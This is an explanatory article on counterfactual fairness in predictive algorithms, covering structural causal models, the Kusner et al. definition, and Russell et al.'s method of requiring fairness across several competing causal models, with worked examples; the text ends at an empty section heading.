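# Counterfactual fairness across several causal models: the method of Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva

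## Causal models, counterfactuals and counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging predictions that computer programs make about people, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan or that a released prisoner will reoffend. A predictor meets the standard if each person would have received the same prediction had their race, sex or other sensitive attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017).

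Nobody can observe the same person with a different race, so comparing the two cases requires a causal model, a set of equations for how a person's circumstances come about. Experts often disagree about which equations are right. The companion paper *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a developer write down several candidate models and train one classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) with a penalty for unfairness in each model. Russell and colleagues call this method Multi-World Fairness, where a "world" is one candidate causal model. The method extends the earlier single-model approach, which uses tools from the study of causation.

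### Causal models

Both papers use Judea Pearl's structural causal models. Each model has three parts, (U, V, F). V is the set of variables that appear in the data, such as race, income or an exam score. U is the set of background variables, which are unobserved causes that nothing else in the model influences. F contains one structural equation for each variable in V, which determines that variable's value from U and other variables in V. Given a value for every background variable, the equations determine everything in V, so Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat an individual as one setting of U.

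Every model has a graph in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from A to X whenever A appears in the equation for X. The descendants of A are the variables you can reach from A by following arrows. Models of this kind contain no loops, so no variable is its own descendant. The graph holds less information than the equations. In an example from the textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), salary equals twice a person's years of schooling plus three times their years in the profession. The graph has an arrow into salary from each of these variables but omits the coefficients 2 and 3.

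An intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting the people who already have that value. Loftus and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model in which Z influences both A and Y, and A also influences Y. With every coefficient equal to one, the equations are A = Z + U_A and Y = A + Z + U_Y. Suppose Z, U_A and U_Y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Among people who happen to have A = 2, the average Y is 3, because a high A tends to come with a high Z. If an experimenter sets A to 2 for everyone, the average Y is 2, because A no longer carries information about Z.

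### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had, for the same person, if another variable had been different. Pearl's method for computing one has three steps. For example, suppose a model has a single feature X with the equation X = 2A + U, where A is 0 or 1, and a person has A = 1 and X = 5.

1. Abduction: use the facts about the person to work out the background variables. Here U = 5 − 2 = 3.
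2. Action: intervene on the variable in question. Here A becomes 0.
3. Prediction: solve the altered equations with the U from the abduction step. Here X = 0 + 3 = 3.

The person's X would have been 3 instead of 5. The calculation concerns the same person in the sense that U stays at 3.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same form, in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income. Income runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2. If he had been an immigrant with the same U, his income would have been 0.7. If the authority's program gives Bob a low probability of fraud as a local earning 0.9, counterfactual fairness requires it to give him a similarly low probability as an immigrant earning 0.7.

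In a model with more variables, changing one can also change those its arrows lead to, directly or through other variables. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a student, Joe, in a model where time in a remedial programme affects homework and both affect an exam score. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average. Homework equals 0.5 times programme time plus a background term, and the score equals 0.7 times programme time plus 0.4 times homework plus another background term. Joe has 0.5 for programme time, 1 for homework and 1.5 for the exam, so both background terms are 0.75. If he had doubled his homework to 2, his score would have been 1.9, but his programme time would not have changed, because no arrow leads back to it. If he had instead raised his programme time to 1.5, his homework would have been 1.5 and his score 2.4. Race and sex usually sit near the top of the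 graph, as programme time does here, so changing them in the model can alter most of what is in a person's file.

The facts do not always determine U. If Joe's teachers knew only his exam score, many combinations of programme time, homework and other factors would be consistent with it. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over U, so the answer to the counterfactual question is also a distribution.

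### The definition

Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the person's other features, Y for the outcome that the developer wants to predict, and Ŷ for the prediction. Let Ŷ(A←a′) stand for the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for all features x and every value a of the sensitive attribute,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

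for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take. In words: take a person whose features are x and whose sensitive attribute is a. Work out the chance that this person receives the prediction y with the attribute as it is, and the chance that the same person would have received y with the attribute changed to a′. The two chances must be equal.

Both sides of the equation condition on the same facts, X = x and A = a, so the definition compares two versions of one person. Comparing two different people with the same X can give a different result. Suppose again that X = 2A + U, and that two people both have X = 5, one with A = 1 and the other with A = 0. Their values of U are 3 and 5, respectively. A predictor that outputs U gives them different predictions, yet it is counterfactually fair, because changing either person's A would not change that person's own prediction.

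The equality requires only that the two predictions have the same probability distribution, so a predictor that tossed a separate coin for each value of A would satisfy it even though the two tosses might differ. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, which requires the two predictions to be identical with probability one, but preferred the looser one. The two versions are equivalent for any predictor that is a fixed function of the background variables.

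A coin toss satisfies the definition but is useless as a prediction. In a later note, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) stresses that the definition does not depend on accuracy. It restricts the information a predictor may use, and the developer is free to build the most accurate predictor within that restriction.

### Why leaving out the sensitive attribute can fail

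Withholding race from a predictor, an approach called fairness through unawareness, can still leave it discriminating by race. Kusner and colleagues show how this happens with an example about car insurance.

An insurer wants to predict each driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive driving, U, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars, X. Race, A, also affects car colour. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars for reasons unrelated to aggression, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. In the graph, arrows run from A and U into X, and from U into Y. An insurer that prices on car colour alone will charge members of that group more for a preference that, in their case, has little to do with accidents.

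Suppose a driver's race A, taste for red cars X and accident rate Y are related by X = 2A + U and Y = U. Half the drivers have A = 1, and U has a variance of 1 and is independent of A. Ordinary regression of Y on X alone gives a slope of 1/2, the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Changing a driver's A from 0 to 1 therefore raises X by 2 and the predicted accident rate by 1, although the true rate does not change. If the regression also uses A, the best-fitting predictor is X − 2A, which equals U exactly. Changing A then leaves the prediction the same because the −2A term cancels the change in X, so the predictor needs the driver's race as an input to remove the influence of race from the colour of the car.

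Adding the sensitive attribute to the regression works here because A has no causal path to Y, but it does not work in general. In a second example from the same paper, a city predicts arrests from residents' neighbourhoods. Segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there, so an arrow runs from X to Y. If Y = U + X, a regression on X and A reproduces Y perfectly, and Y equals 2A + 2U. Its prediction shifts by 2 when A changes, because the regression has also learned the effect of the policing.

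### Predicting from what the attribute does not cause

Kusner and colleagues prove a lemma that applies to both stories. It states that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps. Let W be a variable that no chain of arrows leads to from A. Abduction gives a distribution for the background variables. The action step changes A, but A does not appear in the equation for W or for anything that feeds into W. The prediction step therefore gives W the same distribution whatever the value of A, and the same holds for any function of W.

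Background variables have no causes inside the model, so they are never descendants of A, and any function of U is fair. The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a predictor may use a descendant of A if the influence of A cancels out overall, as it does in X − 2A. This influence does not generally cancel out, so the safe course is to estimate the background variables and predict from those.

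The paper's training procedure, FairLearning, takes a dataset and a causal model as inputs. For each person in the data, it samples several values of U from the distribution the model implies given that person's features and sensitive attribute. When no formula for that distribution is available, it draws the samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique for such cases. It then replaces each person's record with several copies, one for each sampled value of U, and fits an ordinary predictor of Y whose only inputs are U and any observed features that do not descend from A. For a new applicant, the procedure infers a distribution for U from the applicant's file and averages the predictions over it.

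The distinction between Y and Ŷ matters because the recorded outcome may result from discrimination. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, and unemployment leads people to default on loans. Default is then a descendant of A, and a program that predicted it perfectly would not be counterfactually fair. FairLearning still trains on recorded defaults, but it can predict only the part of them explained by variables that A does not influence, so it gives up some accuracy for fairness.

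### Three levels of assumption

How much a developer must assume depends on where the inputs come from, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed features that do not descend from the sensitive attribute A. The developer needs to know only which variables descend from A. In practice, however, race and sex affect so much of a person's life that few or no observed features may qualify.

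At Level 2, the developer assumes that unobserved variables influence the observed ones with some randomness, and infers the unobserved variables from the data. The developer therefore has to make a substantive claim about what these variables are and how they relate to the features.

At Level 3 the equations are fully deterministic. They usually have additive noise, meaning that each feature equals a function of its parents plus an error term, as in X = 2A + U. The developer can then calculate the error term exactly by subtraction and use it as an input to the predictor. This approach extracts the most information from the data, but it requires a strong assumption about individuals. Silva points out that such an equation implies that the same error term applies whatever value A takes, so a person's X under one value of A determines their X under all the others.

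The paper illustrates the levels with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, the law school entrance exam, race and sex. At Level 1 none of these can be used as inputs, since the researchers believe that race and sex affect both the earlier grades and the exam. For Level 2 they assume a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, which influences the earlier grades, the exam and the first-year grades. For Level 3 they predict earlier grades and exam scores from race and sex, then use as inputs the residuals, the part of each student's results that race and sex don't explain.

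The typical prediction error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 for the predictor that used all features and 0.894 for the one that left out race and sex. It was 0.929 for the fair predictor based on the Level 2 model and 0.918 for the one based on Level 3, about 6 and 5 per cent higher than with all features. To test whether the two ordinary predictors were fair, the researchers assumed that the Level 2 model was true, simulated students from it, and changed their race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex hardly affected them because the fitted model contained only a weak link from sex to grades and exam scores. The test could have given different results for the same predictors if the researchers had assumed a different model.

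Every step depends on the causal model. Abduction uses the model's equations to infer U, the action step changes the variables that the equations connect to A, and the lemma uses the graph to determine which variables are safe. If the equation is X = 3A + U instead of X = 2A + U, the person with A = 1 and X = 5 has a U of 2, X would have been 2 rather than 3 if A were 0, and the fair predictor becomes X − 3A. Data may settle a dispute over a coefficient. But Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, including experimental data, so a developer's causal model is always partly conjecture.

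## Why causal models compete, and what fairness in all of them would require

Two developers who use the same dataset and the same definition of fairness can still build different predictors because they disagree about what causes what. Russell and colleagues identify three sources of such disagreement: the arrows in the causal graph, its unobserved variables, and the paths along which the sensitive attribute may fairly influence a prediction. Their example is a university that selects students for an honours programme partly by predicting who will graduate on time.

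### The student example

The university records each student's race (A), whether the student has a job (J), weekly hours of study (S) and, later, whether the student graduates on time (Y). It cannot observe motivation (U). In the simplest graph, arrows run from J and U into S, and from S and U into Y. One set of equations that fits this graph has S = g(J, U) + ε, and Y = 1 whenever h(S, U) ≥ 0. Here g can be any function, h is another function, and ε is random noise.

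This graph leaves out race, but the university believes that race affects which students need a job. The university cites official figures showing that 25 per cent of Asian-American full-time students had jobs, compared with at least 35 per cent of students of other races. A revised graph adds an arrow from A to J. Race now affects graduation through jobs and hours of study, so it also affects the selections of a program that predicts from hours of study. A predictor based on motivation alone would be counterfactually fair.

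Critics may want to add arrows to the graph, because race might affect hours of study by some route other than employment, and a job might affect graduation directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having a job reduces a student's study time by 5 hours a week. Take a student with a job who studies 15 hours and who would have had no job if her race had been different. In the revised graph, she would have studied 20 hours. If her race also directly reduces her study time by 3 hours, she would have studied 23. Adding an arrow from J to Y changes neither number, because graduation is not an input to the predictor. That arrow affects which predictor is most accurate, but not which ones are fair.

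Developers can also agree on every arrow but disagree about the unobserved variables. Suppose a student studies 10 hours more than is usual for someone with her job status. One developer attributes the whole surplus to motivation, which she would have kept if her race had been different. Another thinks half the variation in hours among students with the same job status is chance, which would have turned out differently in the counterfactual case. If motivation and chance are both normally distributed, her expected surplus in that case is 5 hours. Russell and colleagues describe this as a disagreement over how to divide a variable into signal and noise.

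People disagree about which paths are fair because they hold different values. A strict meritocrat might accept the revised graph but hold that students are responsible for how much they study. On this view, the fair comparison is with a student of another race who also studied 15 hours. A developer can build this view into a separate model by omitting the arrows into S in the prediction step, so that S keeps its recorded value while other features change.

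Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, prompted a real dispute of this kind. Loftus and colleagues report that the university admitted about 44.3 per cent of male applicants and 34.6 per cent of female applicants in the autumn of 1973. Individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more women applied to the most selective ones. Kusner and colleagues suggest that the gap is acceptable if choosing a department is an act of free will. The researchers who first analysed the figures concluded that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Both sides can accept the same graph, in which sex affects the choice of department and the department affects admission, and admissions records cannot settle their disagreement about fairness.

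### What data can settle

Some disputes about arrows can be tested against data. In the university's revised graph, race affects hours of study only through jobs, so hours should be unrelated to race among students with the same job status. If they are related, the graph is wrong, provided that motivation doesn't affect who takes a job. If motivation does affect this, race and hours can be related within each group even without an arrow between them.

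The arrow from jobs to graduation is harder to test. Among students who study equally long, those with jobs tend to be more motivated, because they kept up their hours despite working. Motivation also helps them graduate, so jobs and graduation would be related within this group whether or not the arrow exists. An experimenter who could assign both jobs and hours of study could test for the arrow, because with hours fixed, jobs would affect graduation only if it exists.

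Even an ideal experiment gives each participant only one value of A. Its results show how X is distributed under each value, but not what X the same participant would have had under the other value. Two causal models can therefore predict the same results for every experiment and still imply different counterfactual values of X for every person.

### Two worlds that no experiment can tell apart

Let A and U be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. In the independent world, X = U. In the XOR world, X = A XOR U, which is 1 if the two flips differ and 0 if they match.

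Each of the four combinations of A and X has a probability of one quarter in both worlds, so observations cannot distinguish the worlds. Experiments that set A or X cannot distinguish them either, because the other variable is still a fair coin in both. The worlds differ in their counterfactuals. If a person's A had been different, her X would have been the same in the independent world but different in the XOR world. For example, a person with A = 1 and X = 1 has U = 1 in the independent world, so her X would still have been 1 if A had been 0. In the XOR world she has U = 0, so her X would have been 0.

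Emadi (2026) proves in *The Causal Description Gap* that no experiment that fixes chosen variables at chosen values can tell the two worlds apart. If a system has m separate pairs of variables, each following one rule or the other, 2^m models agree on all such experiments. Picking out the right one takes about m more bits of information.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a version of the puzzle that it credits to Pearl, in which a player guesses the result of a coin toss. In the first model, the player wins if the guess is right. In the second, the player wins if the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Guessing heads does no better on average than guessing tails in either model, but changing the guess would always have reversed the result in the first model and never in the second.

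Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, sort people into four types: those whose X is always 0, those whose X is always 1, those whose X equals A, and those whose X is the opposite of A. The independent world contains equal numbers of the first two types, and the XOR world contains equal numbers of the last two. Any mixture of these two populations produces the same data, so the share of people whose X would stay the same if A changed can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) points out that, for binary variables, knowing the graph does not remove this ambiguity.

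Suppose a developer wants a predictor that is exactly fair in both the independent world and the XOR world. Let f(x, a) be its score for a person with feature x and sensitive attribute a.

- In the independent world, changing A leaves X alone, so f(0, 0) = f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) = f(1, 1).
- In the XOR world, changing A also flips X, so f(0, 0) = f(1, 1) and f(0, 1) = f(1, 0).

Together, these equations make all four scores equal, so no informative predictor is fair in both worlds. An informative predictor can be fair in one world, as X is in the independent world and A XOR X is in the XOR world. Each recovers U if the developer has picked the right world. Using a lottery does not help, because the same equations apply to each person's chance of a favourable decision.

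One response is to drop counterfactuals and require only that predictions have the same distribution whether an experimenter sets A to 0 or to 1, which an experiment could check. The predictor X passes this test in both worlds. Loftus and colleagues object that everyone could still receive the opposite prediction if their race were different. This happens in the XOR world, where half the population would gain from the change and half would lose, so the average would stay the same. They also acknowledge the weaker test's appeal, since nobody can observe two counterfactual outcomes together and some statisticians regard such quantities as metaphysical. A developer who wants a guarantee for individuals has to make assumptions that experiments cannot check.

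If the definition conditioned only on a person's A, X would count as fair in the XOR world, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of A. Fawkes and Evans prove that conditioning on all of a predictor's inputs rules this out, because the actual and counterfactual predictions can then have equal distributions only if they are identical with probability one.

### Counting the constraints on a linear score

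With numerical features, a developer can count how much freedom each additional world removes. Suppose the predictor is a linear score, w·x + w_a·a + c. Here x is the list of d features, w is the list of their weights, w_a is the weight on the sensitive attribute, and c is a constant. Suppose also that in world j, changing A from 0 to 1 adds the same amounts, β_j, to everyone's features. This list of amounts is the world's counterfactual shift. The change in A raises the score by w·β_j through the features and by w_a directly, so the score is exactly fair in world j if and only if

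w·β_j + w_a = 0.

For example, suppose the features are a student's earlier grades, X₁, and entrance exam score, X₂, both measured in standard deviations. Students with A = 1 average 0.5 higher in grades and 1 higher on the exam. Three people agree that race causes both gaps and that neither feature affects the other, but they disagree about which causal paths are fair.

- In the strict world, neither path is acceptable, so the shift is (0.5, 1).
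- In the grades-allowed world, influence through grades is acceptable. Grades keep their recorded values, so the shift is (0, 1).
- In the exam-allowed world, influence through the exam is acceptable, so the shift is (0.5, 0).

The weights (w₁, w₂, w_a) are a point in three-dimensional space, and each world confines them to a plane through the origin.

| Worlds in which the score must be fair | Conditions | Weights that remain |
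|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5w₁ + w₂ + w_a = 0 | A plane, which includes (1, 0, −0.5) and (0, 1, −1) |
| Strict and grades-allowed | The condition above, and w₂ + w_a = 0 | A line, the multiples of (0, 1, −1) |
| All three | Both conditions above, and 0.5w₁ + w_a = 0 | Only (0, 0, 0) |

Subtracting the grades-allowed condition from the strict one gives 0.5w₁ = 0, so the score cannot use grades. These two conditions still allow a score of c plus a multiple of X₂ − A. With w₁ = 0, however, the exam-allowed condition makes w_a zero, so w₂ must also be zero and every student receives the score c.

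The three causal worlds can conflict over a single student. Suppose she has A = 1, grades of 1 and an exam score of 2, so the score X₁ + X₂ − 1.5A gives her 1.5. If A had been 0, in the strict world she would have had grades of 0.5 and an exam score of 1, and her score would still be 1.5. In the grades-allowed world, she would have kept her grades of 1 but had an exam score of 1, and her score would be 2. In the exam-allowed world, she would have kept her exam score of 2 but had grades of 0.5, and her score would be 2.5.

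Grades become unusable once someone declares them acceptable, because a more permissive view of a path does not lead to a weaker condition. Someone who objects to the influence of race on grades wants the score to subtract it, as X₁ − 0.5A does. But a person who regards grades as legitimate would consider this subtraction unfair, because it gives students with the same grades different scores according to their race. A score can satisfy both people only if it ignores grades.

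In general, a linear score has d + 1 weights, counting w_a but not the constant c. Each world whose condition does not follow from the others removes one dimension of choice. After d + 1 such worlds, only constant scores remain. If the law or the developer forbids using A as an input, w_a is already zero and d suitable worlds are enough. In the example, the strict and grades-allowed worlds would then be enough.

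How much the worlds restrict a linear score depends on how their shifts are arranged, not on how many worlds there are. A fourth world with a shift of (0.25, 1) lies halfway between the strict and grades-allowed worlds, so any linear score that is fair in both of those is fair there too. A developer who is unsure about one coefficient can therefore cover its whole range by including two values. If a predictor has twenty features and the worlds disagree only about how far race shifts one of them, the weight on that feature must be zero, but the other nineteen remain usable. Linear scores become constant only when the worlds supply as many linearly independent shifts as there are features.

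### Different graphs, same constraint

The condition depends only on the shift, so worlds with different graphs can impose the same condition. Suppose a developer fits the strict world to data and obtains X₁ = 0.5A + U₁ for grades and X₂ = A + U₂ for the exam score. A colleague thinks that the habits behind good grades also help on the exam, and adds an arrow from X₁ to X₂. The fitted equation for the exam score might then be X₂ = 0.7A + 0.6X₁ + U₂′. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the exam score by 0.7 directly and by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through grades. The total is still 1, so the shift is still (0.5, 1).

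This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) derives the general formula for linear models with additive noise. The shift is (I − M)⁻¹v, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix M holds the effects of the features on one another, and v holds the direct effects of A. If A has no causes in the model and shares no hidden causes with the features, the background variables have the same average in both groups. The shift therefore equals the difference between the groups' average features, which the developer can calculate without knowing the graph. When a developer adds an arrow between two features that A already influences directly, the fitted direct effects adjust so that the shift stays the same.

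Each student has different background variables in the two worlds, but because U₂′ = U₂ − 0.6U₁, a linear predictor can produce the same scores from either pair. The colleague's objection therefore doesn't change which linear predictors are fair.

The result has limits. If A had no direct arrow into the exam score, the fitted equation might be X₂ = 0.6X₁ + U₂″, which implies a shift of only 0.3. The developer can reject that model because it also predicts a gap of 0.3 between the groups' average exam scores, and the gap in the data is 1. If something outside the model affects both A and the features, part of the gap may not be an effect of A, and models that fit the data equally well can imply different shifts. The extra arrow from grades to the exam score also matters again when people dispute which causal paths from A should count. If grades keep their recorded values, the exam score shifts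 by 1 without the arrow but by only 0.7 with it.

The linear form is itself an assumption. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* found that, when applied to law school data, the fixed shift in one of Russell and colleagues' models gives some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0.

### When one world is enough

Except in the mixtures of types, each person in the worlds above has one counterfactual version. Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 models allow many, because they replace some equations with probability distributions. Russell and colleagues warn that this creates a second way to get a constant predictor. If one world's counterfactuals can take any value, they write, it "may be the case" that only constant classifiers are fair in both that world and another.

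Suppose X = A + U + noise, where U and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A person has A = 1 and X = 3, so U and the noise add up to 2. The best estimate of each is 1, and the remaining variance of U is 1/2. If the noise were drawn again independently with A set to 0, her X would be normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1.5, so it could take any value.

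Her actual score is a single number, f(3, 1). For exact fairness, her score with A = 0 must equal that number with probability one, whatever value X takes, so f must assign the same score to essentially every file with A = 0. The same argument applies to everyone else with A = 1, so they must all receive that score too. Exact fairness in this one world therefore requires a constant predictor. If the noise had instead stayed the same, her X would have been exactly 2, and X − A would have been a fair predictor.

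The mixtures of coin worlds behave the same way. If a quarter of the population belongs to each of Fawkes and Evans's four types, a person with A = 1 and X = 1 has a 50% chance of keeping X = 1 when A changes. Exact fairness then requires her score to equal both f(1, 0) and f(0, 0). This single world imposes all the equations that previously required two worlds.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to decisions made by lottery. Suppose there are finitely many possible files, and that each person could have had any file in the other group if their race had been different. Fairness requires a person's chance of admission to equal the average chance over those counterfactual files. The highest chance of any file must therefore equal an average over the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every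 file in it has the maximum, so everyone in the other group has that chance. Everyone in the first group must then have it too, because their chances are averages over the other group. For continuous features, the proof needs a further condition that prevents counterfactuals from concentrating on files that are rare in the other group.

The researchers simulated 100,000 college applicants whose race affected their education and hence their test scores. The best counterfactually fair policy admitted everyone with the same probability. Another policy with the same number of places would have produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

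Fawkes and Evans reach a similar result for models whose variables take a limited number of values. In almost all such models, the only exactly fair functions of the features are those that ignore every descendant of A. If every feature descends from A, only constant functions are exactly fair. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models. One exception is X = 2A + U, where U is 0 or 1. Whether X is odd or even depends only on U, so a fair predictor can use it even though X descends from A.

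How much this matters in practice depends on whether such exceptions are realistic. Developers choose exact equations deliberately, so exceptions that make up a negligible share of all possible models may be common among the models a developer lists. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that a constant shift in test scores would permit different admission thresholds for the two groups. But they expect race to affect scores in complex ways that vary from person to person, which would make a constant shift unusual. If they are right, the models that allow an exactly fair predictor are also less believable.

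A Level 2 predictor that could observe U directly would avoid the problem within its own world, but the program has to estimate U from the file. In the example with noise, the estimate is (X − A)/2, which is 1 for the actual person but would average only 0.5 if calculated from her counterfactual file. With another world added, even observing U directly would not guarantee avoiding the problem, because a quantity that stays fixed in one world's counterfactuals may change in another's.

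### Exactly when only constants remain

Russell and colleagues also consider worlds in which each person has one counterfactual version. They argue that as a developer adds worlds with different counterfactuals, only constant classifiers are fair in all of them "in the limit". Whether this happens depends on which files the worlds connect.

A file consists of a person's features and sensitive attribute A. Two files are linked if changing A turns one into the other in at least one world on the list. A predictor is exactly fair in every world if and only if it gives linked files the same score. If chains of links connect every file to every other, a fair predictor must be constant. Otherwise, a developer can give every file in one connected group a score of 1 and all other files a score of 0, and the predictor is fair in every world. So for a finite set of possible files, exact fairness in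 every world requires a constant predictor if and only if the links connect all the files.

The independent and XOR worlds connect all four files in the coin example, but a similar pair of worlds with a continuous feature leaves some files unconnected. Suppose U is normally distributed with mean 0, and that X = U in one world and X = (1 − 2A)U in the other, which reverses the sign of U when A = 1. No experiment can distinguish these worlds either. But changing A never alters the size of X in either world, so a predictor based only on that size is fair in both.

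Nonlinear predictors can also remain fair in sets of worlds where the only fair linear predictors are constant. With one feature and shifts of 0 and 1, every fair linear score is constant, but the score sin(2πX) is fair in both worlds because it repeats whenever X increases by 1. Adding a third world with a shift of √2 rules out every non-constant continuous predictor, because chains of links from any file now come arbitrarily close to every other file. Including every shift between 0 and 1 would rule out all non-constant predictors, even discontinuous ones. For linear scores, that whole range is no more restrictive than its two endpoints.

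A fair predictor can always use a feature that A does not affect in any world. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider adding applicants' age to their admissions example, assuming that age has no causal connection to race. A fair policy could then use age, so it would not have to be constant. But it would still have to ignore test scores, and few colleges would want such a policy.

When counterfactuals are random, the second world in Russell and colleagues' warning is unnecessary if a single world gives every file in the other group a chance of being the person's counterfactual and the predictor sees only the file. The second world matters only for a predictor with direct access to a background variable.

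A short list of models might not meet any of these conditions, so exact fairness across several worlds is sometimes possible, depending on which models the developer accepts. But each new kind of disagreement between models can rule out more of the information that makes a predictor useful. Russell and colleagues therefore relaxed the definition to allow small differences between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions.

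## Approximate counterfactual fairness

Russell and colleagues give two relaxed definitions of counterfactual fairness, one for causal models in which each person has a single counterfactual version and one for models in which a person could have many.

### A tolerance for the change in prediction

Let f(x, a) be a person's prediction, and x(A←a′) the features that the same person would have had, in a given world, if A had been a′. When the world determines these features exactly, Russell and colleagues call f (ε, 0)-approximately counterfactually fair if

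|f(x, a) − f(x(A←a′), a′)| ≤ ε

for every possible file (x, a) and every other value a′. The number ε is the largest change allowed, in the units of the prediction. If f is a probability, ε = 0.05 allows a change of five percentage points. With ε = 0 the condition is the original definition again. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) adopts this version as its working measure and simply calls it counterfactual fairness.

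A predictor is approximately fair in several worlds if it meets the condition in each of them. In the coin example, exact fairness in both the independent world and the XOR world forced all four scores to be equal. With ε = 0.05, a developer can give a score of 0.525 to everyone with X = 1 and 0.475 to everyone with X = 0. Changing A then has no effect on the score in the independent world and changes it by 0.05 in the XOR world. No two scores in this example can differ by more than 0.1, because each link between two files allows a difference of at most ε and no two files are more than two links apart.

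For a linear score, the condition in world j becomes |w·β_j + w_a| ≤ ε. The weights can now lie anywhere in the slab between two parallel planes instead of on a single plane, and slabs around the origin always overlap. In the three worlds that differed on grades and exam scores, only constant scores were exactly fair. Raising A from 0 to 1 changes the score 0.1(X₁ + X₂ − A) by 0.05 in the strict world, by 0 in the grades-allowed world and by −0.05 in the exam-allowed world. This score therefore uses both features and satisfies the definition in all three worlds with ε = 0.05.

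### A probability for uncertain counterfactuals

If the file leaves some background variables uncertain, the person's counterfactual features are random. A predictor is then (ε, δ)-approximately counterfactually fair if

P(|f(x, a) − f(X(A←a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

for every file and every a′. The change may exceed ε, but only with probability δ or less. The probability comes from the distribution of U that abduction yields.

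So δ limits a probability for each person, not a share of the population. With δ = 0.05, Russell and colleagues' definition exempts nobody, and each person faces at most a 5 per cent chance of a change larger than the tolerance. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) relaxes a different standard, that similar people should get similar treatment, by exempting a small fraction of pairs of people, so a few people could receive no protection at all. In Russell and colleagues' definition, the limit applies to each alternative value of A separately, so if A has several values, the chance that at least one comparison exceeds the tolerance can be higher than δ.

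In the earlier world where X = A + U + noise, the person with A = 1 and X = 3 has a counterfactual X with mean 1 and variance 1.5. If the predictor is 0.5 + 0.02(X − A), her actual score is 0.54, and her counterfactual score averages 0.52 with a standard deviation of about 0.024. The two scores differ by more than 0.05 with a probability of about 11 per cent, so the condition holds for her with δ = 0.12 but fails with δ = 0.1.

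The condition must also hold for everybody else. For a person with A = 1 and X = 6, the average change is 0.05, so the change exceeds the tolerance about half the time. X has no upper limit in this world, and as it rises, the chance of a violation approaches one. This predictor therefore fails the definition for every δ below 1, even though people with such high values of X are rare. In their experiments, Russell and colleagues accept a predictor if the condition holds for 95 per cent of individuals, although the definition requires it to hold for all of them.

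### Equal values and equal distributions

When ε and δ are both zero, the two predictions must be equal with probability one. Kusner and colleagues considered this condition, which is stricter than the original definition.

A predictor that adds its own noise can satisfy the original definition but fail the relaxed one. Suppose a program calculates 0.6 for an applicant whatever her race, then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, drawn separately for each value of A. Her actual and counterfactual predictions have the same distribution, so the program is counterfactually fair in the original sense. But the two predictions are almost never equal, and their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07 and exceeds 0.05 in size 48 per cent of the time. If the noise counts as a background variable, the program fails the relaxed definition with ε = 0.05 unless δ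 is at least 0.48. The developer could fix this by generating the noise from the applicant's reference number, which would make it the same for both values of A.

Kusner and colleagues doubted that such noise would be unfair. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) distinguishes a version of counterfactual fairness that requires no difference for any individual from one that compares probabilities across a population. Silva replies that the original definition still concerns individuals. He chose to compare distributions to make the conditioning on a person's own features and sensitive attribute explicit, and he calls the cases in which the two requirements differ "essentially useless scenarios".

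The two requirements coincide for a program that always gives the same output for the same file, but the output of many newer programs varies. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied clinical agents, which are programs built on language models that make decisions about patients. They ran one agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, unchanged, and its decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of the pairs of runs. An auditor who changed only the patient's race in the text would see about that many differences even if race had no effect. The researchers also show that, for a yes-or-no decision, a real effect adds only its square to the expected rate of differences, so a shift of 0.1 in the probability of a decision adds 0.01. A test of whether two outputs are equal can therefore mostly measure noise when the program is noisy, and comparing the distributions of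 outputs over repeated runs is more informative. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that changing a word in a patient's record is not a counterfactual from a causal model, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

### The average excess over the tolerance

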